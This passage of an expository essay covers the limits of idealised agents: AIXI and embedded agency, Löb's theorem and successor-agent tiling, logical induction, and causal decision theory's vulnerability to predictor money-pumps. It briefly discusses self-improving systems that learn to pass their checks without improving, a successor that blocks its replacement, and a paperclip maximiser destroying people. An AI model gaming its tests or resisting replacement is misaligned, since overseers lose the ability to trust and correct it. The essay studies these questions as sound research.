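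AIXI can't reflect on whether its prior is justified. It can revise its probabilities only by Bayes' rule, so if its prior leads it never to gather the relevant evidence, it has no other way to reconsider. A person who has never opened a door because they believe it is dangerous can ask why they believe that, and may remember that they never had a good reason.

### Agents that include themselves in the world

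AIXI can't be one of its own hypotheses, because they are all computable and AIXI is not. For the same reason, it can't form an accurate model of a world that contains another AIXI.

Simply adding the missing hypothesis doesn't work. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, using two agents that each have a list of strategies the other might use. Agent A's best strategy may be missing from agent B's list. Adding it changes B's beliefs and therefore B's best strategy, which may now be missing from A's list. Adding that one changes A's best strategy again. The lists have to be rich enough from the start to include the best strategies of agents that reason with those same lists.

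Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano found a way to do this in 2015 with reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that reports whether a program will output 1 with a probability above a given level, even if the program itself uses the oracle. The oracle avoids paradox by tossing a fair coin to choose its answer when the probability is exactly at that level. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, and then do the opposite of the prediction. A definite yes or no would be wrong, but if the oracle tosses a coin, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is the case where a random answer is correct.

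Researchers at MIRI used such an oracle to build a version of AIXI whose hypotheses include worlds that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent and perhaps underrated approach, partly because an algorithm can approximate it, and that algorithm can stop at any time and improves the longer it runs. The approach's main weakness is that the agent still has unlimited computing power. It is unclear what the theory implies about a machine deciding whether to make itself smarter.

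A more direct repair is to let the agent predict its own actions along with everything else. Wyeth and Hutter analysed a version of AIXI that does this, in an environment that simply repeats the agent's last action back to it. A person would notice the pattern within a few rounds but, surprisingly, the agent never reliably learns it for some sequences of actions. Rescaling the agent's probabilities so that they always add up to 1 lets it learn this environment and every other computable environment that involves no chance. The proof of the failure assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence itself.

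Meulemans and colleagues combine these ideas in agents that form beliefs about whole universes, each containing the agent, its surroundings and any other agents. The researchers proved that a suitable prediction method exists that covers all computable universes as well as universes in which other agents use the same method. Such agents come to predict one another correctly, even though each knows that the others are predicting it. They also learn about others from themselves, because a universe of similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one of different agents, and so is more likely by Occam's razor.

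This largely solves the anvil problem. The agent's hypotheses now include universes in which a blow to the computer makes the agent's later actions worse. An agent that predicted its later actions, instead of assuming that they would be the best possible, could turn down the technician's offer. The problem of uncomputable worlds remains, since Dai's argument also applies to the wider set of hypotheses. No computer could run these agents exactly, either.

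### Whether the measure is wrong

The formula for Υ treats the agent and the environment as separate things that exchange signals, so no environment in the sum can damage the agent's internal workings. An agent could therefore get the highest possible score without knowing something a child knows, that it can be injured.

Legg and Hutter could reply that the score does what they designed it to do. They wrote that they don't care how an agent works internally as long as it performs well, and they deliberately left out limits on computing resources. On this view, AIXI is a mathematical rule for turning observations into actions. A rule has no processors, so ignoring them is not a mistake. It becomes a mistake only when someone builds a machine that approximates the rule and applies AIXI's assumptions to its own body.

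The reply is fair, but it means the scale doesn't measure what most people want to know about a superintelligence. AIXI never miscalculates, so it would gain nothing by checking its work or rewriting its own code. Wyeth makes this point about self-improvement, which he thinks is better seen as a way for a weak approximation to become a stronger one. Any machine that people could build will miscalculate, and can be damaged, copied or upgraded. The abilities AIXI lacks are therefore most useful to the systems below it on the scale, and a system that scored close to AIXI on the tests in E might still be poor at all of these abilities.

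Genewein and colleagues concede much of this. They acknowledge that AIXI is incomputable and can't consider itself part of its environment, though they credit Meulemans and colleagues with addressing the second shortcoming. They also accept that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to work in ours. One could restrict the test to tasks people care about, but then many of the proofs that make AIXI a useful limit would no longer hold.

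By their working definition, AIXI is far beyond superintelligence. By Arbital's definition, it probably isn't superintelligent if it has to run on a machine, because people can predict some of its errors. It would also fail the human obsolescence test, because it would sell its own processors unless a sensible adviser stopped it.

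## Löb's theorem: reasoners that cannot vouch for their own proofs

AIXI overlooks its own hardware because none of its hypotheses includes that hardware. But even a reasoner that has a complete description of itself and believes only what it has proved can be unable to show that its proofs are reliable. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

### The theorem

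A theory, in this context, is a fixed set of axioms and rules of deduction, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Any theory T that includes basic arithmetic can also reason about proofs, because we can encode a proof as a number and check it by calculation. Write ⊢ P for "T proves P", and □P for the arithmetical sentence that means "T has a proof of P". Löb's theorem is:

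If ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P.

In words, if T proves "if P is provable, then P", then T already proves P.

This is surprising, because "if P is provable, then P" seems like something any sensible theory should prove for every P, true or false. When P is 0 = 1, the statement amounts to saying that 0 = 1 is not provable. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves this also proves 0 = 1. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that if a theory of this kind is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, it cannot prove that it is consistent.

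The proof uses a sentence L that means "if T proves this sentence, then P". In symbols, ⊢ L ↔ (□L → P). Assume that ⊢ □P → P.

1. If T proves L, then T proves □L → P, because that is what L means.
2. If T proves L, then T also proves □L, because it can check the proof.
3. So if T proves L, it proves P. T can follow this argument itself, so ⊢ □L → □P.
4. Combining this with the assumption gives ⊢ □L → P.
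5. That is what L means, so T proves L.
6. By step 3, T proves P.

Most of this also applies outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy, also meet the theorem's conditions. Several of them include the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. If such a logic also allows sentences like L, Löb's theorem implies that the agent knows everything, including contradictions. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid this.

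### An agent that acts only on proofs

Engineers already use formal logic to check software whose failure would do serious harm, such as autopilots. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) suggest in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that a machine might need something similar before it builds a machine smarter than itself. Suppose an agent's goal G is that nobody gets hurt, and it takes an action b only if the formal system T proves b → G.

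The agent now considers building a faster successor that uses the same theory and the same rule. It can't check all the successor's actions in advance, because if it could, the successor wouldn't be any smarter. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, in a 2013 draft paper on "tiling agents". Soares and Fallenstein write that existing techniques could verify that a drone obeys its rules of engagement, but an artificial general running a whole war would have to invent strategies that nobody had checked.

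So the agent has to reason about the successor in general terms:

1. The successor will do b only if T proves b → G.
2. If T proves b → G, then b does lead to G.
3. So whatever the successor does will lead to G.

The agent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's code. Step 2 has the form □P → P, so T proves it only for actions that T already proves to be safe. For example, if T doesn't prove that opening a dam above a town is safe, it also doesn't prove "if the successor proves that opening the dam is safe, then it is safe". As far as the agent can prove, the successor might prove that opening the dam is safe, open it and flood the town. The agent can't rule this out by showing that no such proof exists. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so showing that T fails to prove even one sentence would show that T is consistent, and T can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

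The agent can still act on its own proofs without any general principle about them. Once it has proved that closing a valve is safe, it closes the valve. It could also build a successor that submits every proof to it for approval, but then the successor could act only as fast as the agent could check the proofs.

The obstacle also affects an agent that changes itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers a machine that aims to rewrite its code to become more intelligent. It would first try to make sure that everything it proves afterwards will be true, but it can't even prove that its present reasoning is sound.

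### A weaker theory in every generation

The agent can, however, approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ plus an axiom for each sentence stating that if T₀ proves the sentence, it is true. T₂ adds the same axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can approve one that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀, where the chain ends.

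An agent that expects a thousand upgrades must therefore start with T₁₀₀₀, because each upgrade uses up one level. Combining all these theories into one that justifies trust in each of them delays the end but doesn't prevent it. The first successor must use some particular theory, perhaps T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, which allows only a finite number of further upgrades. The agents at the end of the chain may be much faster than their ancestors, but they are less able to approve successors.

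Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted agents that "tile", meaning that they approve successors like themselves, which approve others like themselves, and so on. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency*, they found two ways to build an infinite sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and no agent's theory falls below a chosen strength. They considered these only a partial answer, and left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should judge its successors.

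### Probability in place of proof

Giving up proof may be a smaller loss than it seems. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that, except in pure mathematics, an agent's proofs are no more reliable than statistical estimates, because they depend on the probabilities it assumes for different environments and for the reliability of its own memory. For example, a proof that opening a dam is safe could be wrong if the map of the valley is wrong.

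But probabilities don't remove the difficulty by themselves. A reasoner can consider a sentence G that means "my probability for G is less than 1". If the reasoner knows its own probabilities exactly and gives G a probability of 0.9, it knows that G is true and should give it 1. But if it gives G a probability of 1, it knows that G is false. Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2013), in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, avoided the contradiction by letting a reasoner know its own probabilities to any finite precision but not exactly. It then gives G a probability of 1, and is certain that this probability is less than 1 by an amount too small to measure. That belief is false, but only by that amount. They proved that such probabilities exist, but no computer could calculate them.

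*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm, which a computer could run in principle, that gives probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats each probability as the price of a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true, so a statement with a probability of 30 per cent costs 30 cents. The algorithm itself simulates traders who look for patterns in the prices, and it sets prices so that no trader using a fast method can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If it kept overpricing statements of some recognisable kind, a trader could keep profiting by selling them, so it learns not to. If there is no quick way to predict distant digits of pi, for example, it learns to give a probability of about 10 per cent to the claim that a given one is a 7.

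Such a reasoner, called a logical inductor, also learns to trust the theory whose proofs it studies. Each day it can consider the claim that no proof shorter than some length derives a contradiction from the theory, and that length may grow as fast as any computable function. If the theory is consistent, the inductor's probability for these claims approaches 1. But its probability that no proof of any length derives a contradiction always stays below 1, as we would expect from Gödel's theorem.

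It learns to trust itself as well. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter version of the work, set this property beside the principle that Löb's theorem forbids:

| | Principle | Can a consistent reasoner have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | □P → P, for every P | No |
| Probability | Pr_now(P given that Pr_later(P) > p) is at least about p | Yes, with a small blur around p |

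If a logical inductor learns that it will later consider P more than 95 per cent likely, it considers P at least about 95 per cent likely now. The theorem blurs the threshold, so that with a threshold of 0.95 and a blur of 0.01, a later probability of 0.957 counts as 70 per cent above the threshold, and one of 0.96 counts fully. The blur is needed because of sentences like "tomorrow I will give this sentence a probability below 50 per cent". Someone who learns that tomorrow's probability will be 50 per cent or more should conclude that the sentence is false and give it 0, but a sharp threshold would require at least 50 per cent. The inductor's probability for the sentence settles so close to 50 per cent that no fast trader can predict which side it will fall on.

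This is much closer to how people trust themselves than a proof would be. But Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't choose actions. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, so nobody can say when its trust in itself becomes justified. Small doubts also add up. If each of 2,000 upgrades independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of being sound, the chance that all of them are sound is about 14 per cent.

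*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches proofs of tiling for agents that maximise expected utility, choosing the action whose results they expect to be best. These agents follow updateless decision theory, which roughly tells an agent to do what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned its situation. If such an agent chooses its responses to every possible situation at once, it never prefers to modify itself, because it could have included the effect of any modification in the original choice. This assumes that the world treats agents according to what they do, not how they think. Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because an agent that makes only one decision has no later decisions to trust.

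They also have a result for an agent that chooses its response to one situation at a time and knows only which rule its later self will follow. This agent has no reason to modify itself either, but the proof needs stronger assumptions. Each modification may change the response to only one situation, and the agent must value its later choice at least as highly as it would if it knew what the choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They hope to replace this assumption with something like logical induction. But a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so it isn't clear what such an agent should have wanted to commit to at the start.

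### Do people have the same gap?

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine is an adequate model of a mind. For any consistent machine that can do arithmetic, Gödel's method produces a sentence that means "this machine does not prove this sentence". If the machine proved the sentence, it could also prove that it had done so, which would contradict the sentence. So the machine doesn't prove the sentence, and the sentence is true. Lucas held that we can see this truth, although the machine can't prove it. Penrose later defended a similar argument, which led him to look for uncomputable physics in the brain.

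The argument depends on our knowing that the machine is consistent. The machine can prove "if I am consistent, this sentence is true", so a person who sees that the sentence is true has only added a belief in the machine's consistency. Such beliefs can be wrong. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a few axioms that he took to be truths of logic, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 to show that they led to a contradiction. Nobody could be sure that a machine as complicated as a brain was consistent.

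C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. The sentence is therefore true, and everyone except Lucas can consistently say so. This would be true even if Lucas's brain used uncomputable physics.

Lucas might answer that this shows only what he can say, and that he can see why the sentence is true. But we can change the sentence to "Lucas does not believe this sentence". If he believes it, it is false, and if he doesn't, there is a truth he doesn't believe. He can still work out that if he doesn't believe the sentence, it is true, just as the machine can work out that if it is consistent, its sentence is true.

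A definition of superintelligence that required a system to prove its own reasoning sound would therefore exclude every consistent reasoner of this kind, however capable. It seems more sensible to treat this inability like a draw at tic-tac-toe, which Arbital's definition doesn't count as a defect. The relevant test is whether the system judges its own reasoning at least as well as people judge theirs.

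An agent that acts only on proofs would fail that test. Suppose engineers have examined a proposed upgrade for years and found nothing wrong. People who shared the agent's goal would install it, but the agent would refuse because it couldn't prove that the upgraded version's proofs were sound. Its opponents could predict this and overtake it by upgrading their own machines. The agent could know exactly why it was falling behind, since T can prove Löb's theorem. But it couldn't adopt a looser rule itself, because an agent with that rule would be a successor it couldn't approve. Its designers could change the rule, though, or give it something like a logical inductor's trust in itself from the start.

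### Improvement by trial

People have improved their tools, and even their methods of reasoning, without proving that the new ones were sound. Doctors, for example, adopted randomised trials because they had seen other methods mislead them. A machine could likewise improve itself by trial and error.

Some AI agents already improve their own code in this way. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", which rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues studied a more practical kind of agent, which edits its code and keeps versions that score well on programming tests. They found that a version's score poorly predicts how good its later modifications will be, so they judge each version by how well its descendants perform.

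Testing upgrades by trial has limits that resemble Löb's. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved that no check that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. For any such check, someone could write an upgrade that runs the check on itself, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected, so the check is wrong either way. The result still holds if the check can use randomness and be wrong up to a third of the time.

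The upgrade in this proof is contrived, but Moser and colleagues argue that the problem is practical, because anything that proposes upgrades and can anticipate the check may learn to pass it instead of improving. They also show that a check with a fixed time limit and a finite list of proposals can give guarantees about the score on its own tests, but they construct a series of upgrades that each raise this score while lowering true performance.

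Soares and Fallenstein add that a search for good results may exploit features of the test that nobody thought of. In one experiment, an evolutionary algorithm had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The resulting design used the tracks on a circuit board as a makeshift radio to pick up and amplify signals from nearby computers. It passed the test, but presumably would have failed in a room without other computers.

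So trial works best when failures show up in the tests and people can return to the old version. Even if a successor makes 10,000 independent test decisions without a disaster, we can be only about 95 per cent confident that its disaster rate is below 3 in 10,000. That rate would still allow about 300 disasters in a million real decisions, and real decisions may differ from the tests. People accept such risks with most tools because a bad tool rarely stops them from going back to a better one. A successor that runs its own tests, or can block its replacement, takes that option away.

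A check can avoid accepting any bad upgrade by rejecting every upgrade it can't confirm, including good ones. A machine could therefore require proof for the few changes that might be impossible to undo and use trial for the rest. *Paradoxes of rational agency* mentions another option, which is to restrict which parts of its source code the machine may rewrite. The protected part could include the tests and the code that restores an earlier version, but then any fault there would remain until someone else repaired it.

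## Causal decision theory: a capable agent that can be drained of money

A machine could predict events well and check its own proofs, and still lose money because of its decision rule. Most decision theorists agree that an agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. They disagree about which probabilities to use.

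The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who decides not to study for an exam. The student reasons that studying is wasted effort for someone who is going to pass, and also for someone who is going to fail. This ignores the fact that studying makes passing more likely, so the probabilities must depend on the option. Two theories differ about how:

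- Evidential decision theory uses the probability of an outcome given that the agent takes the option. It treats the choice as evidence about the world, like any other fact.
- Causal decision theory uses the probability that the outcome would occur if the agent took the option. It counts only what the choice can influence.

The theories usually agree, but they can conflict when an act is a sign of something it doesn't cause. Suppose smoking were harmless, but a lesion caused both lung cancer and a desire to smoke. Smoking would then be evidence that you were likely to get cancer, so a simple evidential agent would avoid it. A causal agent who enjoyed smoking would keep smoking, since stopping wouldn't remove the lesion. The causal answer seems right here, and the encyclopedia describes causal theory as the prevailing view among those who distinguish the two.

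### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known problem on which the theories conflict, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. It can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Earlier, a predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Yudkowsky and Soares assume in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) that she is right 99 per cent of the time.

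An evidential agent calculates its average winnings given each choice:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

It takes one box. The predictor doesn't have to be this good, because taking one box pays more on average whenever she is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

A causal agent reasons that the opaque box is already either full or empty, and that its choice cannot change this. Let q be its probability that the box is full. Taking only the opaque box is then worth $1,000,000 × q, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. So it takes both, and usually leaves with $1,000.

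Causal theorists usually explain their smaller winnings by saying that the problem rewards irrationality. The predictor fills the box for people it expects to make the mistake of leaving $1,000 behind. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz accepts that nearly everyone who takes one box gets a million dollars, but he holds that this choice is irrational and that taking both boxes is rational. Similarly, if a billionaire gave a million dollars to everyone who believed in astrology, the believers would be richer, but astrology would still be false.

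Causal theorists add that people who took both boxes and got $1,000 never had an opportunity to get more, because their opaque box was empty. Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, argues that some philosophers can't use this defence. In a Frankfurt case, a person freely decides to do something, but a hidden device would have forced them to do it if they had been about to decide otherwise. Defenders of these cases typically say the device takes away the person's opportunity to act differently. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this claim must give up the opportunity defence.

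### The two-box money argument

Newcomb's problem leaves the causal agent poorer than other agents, but never makes it pay for anything it would be better off without. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, looked for a case in which the agent pays even though it could decline and lose nothing.

In their example, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither, and cares only about average winnings. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't buy. Both of them know that she is right 75 per cent of the time, and the buyer has no way of choosing at random that she can't predict. The buyer's profit or loss is:

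| Seller's prediction | Buy box 1 | Buy box 2 | Buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | −$1 | +$2 | $0 |
| Box 2 | +$2 | −$1 | $0 |
| Nothing | +$2 | +$2 | $0 |

Whatever the seller predicted, at least one box is full. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted box 1, box 2 and nothing. Box 1 is full with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1, so at least one box is full with probability one half or more. The buyer therefore expects that box to hold at least $1.50. A causal buyer treats the contents as fixed, expects a profit of at least 50 cents, and buys.

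But the seller probably predicted that purchase. The box the buyer chooses is full only 25 per cent of the time, so on average it holds 75 cents and the buyer loses 25 cents. Over 10,000 rounds, the buyer loses about $2,500. An evidential buyer considers what each box would probably contain given that they chose it, and so buys nothing.

Thinking harder doesn't help the causal buyer. Suppose it starts with p₁ = 0.6, p₂ = 0.3 and p₀ = 0.1. It then expects $1.20 in box 1 and $2.10 in box 2, so it leans towards box 2. If it notices this, it realises that the seller probably predicted box 2, which makes box 1 look better, and so on. The encyclopedia describes the same instability in an older story about a man who knows that Death will look for him in either Damascus or Aleppo. Death predicts people well, so whichever city the man chooses, he has evidence that the other would be safer. The buyer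 might settle on even odds between the boxes, but it would then expect $1.50 in each and still buy one.

The seller doesn't have to be a good predictor. If she is right only 55 per cent of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer then expects at least $1.05 from one of them and buys it, but gets only about 95 cents on average (0.45 × $2.10). This is more of a practical worry than Newcomb's problem, because few people would want to give away millions of dollars, but anyone who can predict a causal agent slightly better than chance has a reason to sell it boxes.

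Oesterheld and Conitzer also turned the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The causal agent can't commit on Monday to refusing the boxes, and it knows that on Tuesday it will buy one and lose 25 cents on average. So it pays the 20 cents, although refusing both offers would have cost nothing. Philosophers call a set of offers a Dutch book if accepting them guarantees a loss. Demski made a related argument in *Dutch-Booking CDT*.

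### Replies to the money argument

By its own calculations, a causal agent never strictly prefers to choose a box by tossing a coin, so a causal theorist can't simply reply that a rational buyer would be unpredictable. A buyer that tossed a coin the seller couldn't predict would find $3 half the time and make an average profit of 50 cents a round. But a causal agent is at best indifferent between the boxes, and it could break the tie in a predictable way. The seller can also discourage coin tosses by watching for them and emptying both boxes if she sees one. Tossing the coin then causes a loss, so the agent goes back to choosing directly. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its code, she can predict its choice by running it.

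A more promising reply is that the buyer shouldn't have exact probabilities for the seller's prediction. Borchert's *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision* (2023) argues that a similar counterexample to causal theory fails if evidence can be too unspecific to support exact probabilities, and Borchert thinks the point also applies to the two-box sale. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe how such a buyer might consider a range of probabilities and judge each option by whichever is worst for that option. For each box, some of these probabilities make it likely to be empty, so the buyer takes neither. In Newcomb's problem it still takes both boxes, since that is $1,000 better on every probability. But it also turns down good bargains whenever it can't rule out that the box is probably empty.

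Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, makes a similar defence based on attitudes to risk. In such cases, causal theory favours the risky option only for a risk-neutral agent. A simple calculation suggests that this defence protects the buyer only against some sellers. Suppose the buyer weights losses 2.5 times as heavily as gains. At even odds it refuses a box that might contain $3, because a $2 gain doesn't make up for a loss that feels like $2.50. If the seller raises the prize to $3.75, the buyer accepts and still loses about 6 cents a round on average. A buyer that weighted losses four times as heavily as gains would be safe from this seller, but not from one who was right 90 per cent of the time. That seller could offer $6 and make an average of 40 cents a round.

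One reply to the certain loss in the Monday version is that a sequence of choices is rational if each choice in it is rational, because nobody can make all the choices at once. The encyclopedia reports this as a common view. Paying on Monday is sensible given what will happen on Tuesday, and buying on Tuesday is sensible by causal standards. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that agents may sometimes change their minds in this way. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent would pay to commit itself to one box before the prediction and would take both afterwards, because by then it can no longer influence what the box contains. But the agent loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday, and the simpler version involves no sequence of choices. Schwarz's *More troublesome sequential choices* discusses the Monday offer together with a similar puzzle from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow.

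Some philosophers would like to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and still refuse risky deals with predictors. Borchert and Spencer show how difficult this is in *Newcomb, Frustrated*, with a problem in which an agent can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that together contain $100. The predictor has divided the $100 so that the agent will probably be disappointed whichever box it picks. The agent must expect at least one box to hold $50 or more on average, so a standard causal agent rejects the envelope. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells go further and reject the principle behind the usual argument for taking both boxes, that an agent should never choose an option if another would be better however things stand beyond its control. They still think taking both is right, but for a different reason.

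The reply about unspecific evidence seems the strongest of these, because it lets the agent refuse no matter how much the seller offers. But it changes how the agent handles probabilities, so the scheme still works on an ordinary causal agent.

### Could the agent notice the problem and repair it?

KataGo kept losing partly because it had no record of its defeats, but the causal agent could keep losing even with a complete record. After 1,000 purchases, it would have found about 250 full boxes, as it expected. It correctly estimates how often the boxes it buys are full, but its decision rule doesn't use that estimate.

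The agent would, however, take account of how its behaviour affects later sales. At even odds, it expects to gain 50 cents from today's box and lose 25 cents on each future purchase, so it refuses today's box if doing so would prevent three or more later purchases. A seller can get round this by continuing to make offers whatever the agent does, or by making a single offer with very high stakes.

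A more thorough repair would be for the agent to rewrite its own decision rule. Suppose it learns on Monday that a predictor will examine it on Friday and set up Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If it rewrites itself before Friday to take one box, it can expect $990,000 instead of $11,000. The rewriting would cause the difference, so it is rational under causal decision theory. The encyclopedia makes the corresponding point about people, who may rationally cultivate a disposition to take one box even if the act itself is irrational. According to *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), a causal agent would rewrite its code this way if it could, but would still take both boxes if it had not done so before facing the problem.

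The rule it would choose for itself is peculiar, though. People who discuss these questions online call it XDT or "Son-of-CDT". The new rule takes account of a prediction only if the rewriting could influence it:

| What the predictor examines | Can Monday's rewriting affect it? | What the new agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself, on Friday | Yes | One box |
| The agent itself, on the Sunday before | No | Both boxes |
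| A copy that she made on that Sunday and runs on Friday | No | Both boxes |

In the last row, the predictor does her calculation after the change but uses a copy that the change didn't affect, so the date of the prediction isn't what matters. An opponent who stole the program early could therefore run it forward, see how it would rewrite itself, and keep predicting its successor.

The two-box sale has the same limit. If the agent can rewrite itself before the seller makes her prediction, it will make itself refuse the boxes, which is better than losing an average of 25 cents. But if it first hears about the sale on Monday, after she has made her prediction, it would still expect to gain at least 50 cents by committing itself to buy one of the boxes. It would rewrite itself to guarantee the purchase, and would lose the 25 cents on average.

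Oesterheld and Conitzer consider telling the agent to follow whatever plan it would have chosen earlier. They find that this avoids the certain loss in the Monday version but not the average loss in the basic sale, where there is no earlier decision. It also makes the agent's choices depend on irrelevant details. Suppose that on Thursday the agent decides whether to eat a peppermint, on Friday a predictor examines it, and on Saturday it faces Newcomb's problem. If it follows the plan it would have preferred at its first decision, it takes one box. Without the peppermint, its first decision would come after the prediction, and it would take both boxes.

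*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) explores whether an agent could keep the causal rule and still justify the best advance plan by changing its beliefs about where it is in the world. For example, the predictor might work by simulating the agent. If the agent thinks there is an even chance that it is the simulation, then taking one box has an even chance of causing the real box to contain $1,000,000, which easily outweighs giving up $1,000. But the agent needs a good reason to think it might be a simulation, and it might not have one if the predictor relied on statistics about similar agents.

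### Changing a decision rule by philosophical reasoning

Dai discussed the limits of this self-repair in the comments on Stuart Armstrong's post *General purpose intelligence*. Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, was defending the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Dai thought it was too confident to call the alternative "very unlikely", because humans use philosophical reasoning both to improve their decision theories and to choose some of their goals, so one ability might be responsible for both. Dai contrasted humans with a causal AI that changes into XDT and is then "stuck with that".

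Another commenter argued that an agent with a definite goal would never abandon it for philosophical reasons. Dai replied that such an agent wouldn't change its decision theory for philosophical reasons either, which might limit its power. The commenter answered that the agent wouldn't need philosophy, because a causal agent that expected to face Newcomb's problem could see that it would do better with timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's earlier theory. An agent using that theory chooses as if it were deciding for everything that reasons the way it does, including an accurate predictor's model of it. Dai pointed out that the causal agent would choose XDT instead, and so could not cooperate on the basis of shared reasoning with agents that lived before the change or in other possible worlds. The commenter conceded this but maintained that agents can change their decision theories because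 the change serves their goals.

Both seem to be right. A causal agent can change its rule without any philosophy, but it uses causal theory to judge the candidates. It asks which rule would cause the best results from now on, but never whether causing good results is the right standard. A philosopher can question that standard by comparing verdicts on different examples. Armstrong's objections to Dai leave room for this kind of progress, since he treats all philosophical progress as making better decisions given a goal, not as having better goals.

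It is less clear that philosophical reasoning would lead the agent away from causal theory. Philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem for over half a century, and many still favor taking both boxes. A causal agent with excellent philosophical judgement might study the debate and conclude that its rule was right.

### What counts as a better plan

This disagreement makes Yudkowsky's notion of instrumental efficiency ambiguous. An agent is instrumentally efficient if people can't find a plan that better satisfies its preferences. In Newcomb's problem, the person and the agent both want money and agree on every fact about the boxes. The person recommends taking one box because people who do so average $990,000. The agent replies that taking both would bring it $1,000 more. Yudkowsky's formula compares E[U | π₀] with E[U | π₁], which is the evidential comparison if the bar denotes conditional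 expectation. A causal theorist would instead compare the utility that each plan would bring about.

Counting the winnings doesn't settle the matter, because there are two ways to do it. Suppose that 1,000 people face Newcomb's problem. If they choose for themselves, those who take one box win far more on average. Now suppose that, after the predictor has filled the boxes, an unpredictable coin decides who takes one box and who takes both. The two groups will have full boxes about equally often, so those who take both will average about $1,000 more. Similarly, purchases in the two-box sale lose 25 cents on average when agents choose for themselves, but make money when such a coin decides. Causal theorists think the coin experiment shows what a choice is worth, as a randomized trial does for a new medicine, while evidential theorists reply that the agent isn't choosing by coin.

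Switching to evidential theory wouldn't remove every disagreement of this kind. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, an evidential agent that can see the million takes both boxes, because its choice is no longer evidence about what they contain. A good predictor therefore seldom gives it a full box. Before looking, the agent would have paid to commit itself to taking only one box. Conitzer also constructed a Dutch book against evidential agents, based on a puzzle about a person who loses their memory between awakenings.

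The same ambiguity affects Genewein and colleagues' human obsolescence test, which checks whether people can still improve on the system's results. A person who vetoed every purchase from the seller would save the agent 25 cents a round, so judged by its bank balance, the agent still needs people. But once the seller had filled the boxes, the agent would see a veto as interference, because it would be stopped from paying $1 for a box it expected to hold at least $1.50. If, before the seller made her predictions, someone offered to veto every purchase, the agent would pay up to 25 cents a round for the service.

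## The paperclip maximiser: must a superintelligence be able to question its goals?

The causal agent could rewrite its decision rule, but it used the old rule to judge the new one. An agent that examined its goals might likewise use its current goals to judge new ones. In Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser turns the whole Earth into paperclips, including the people who told it to make them.

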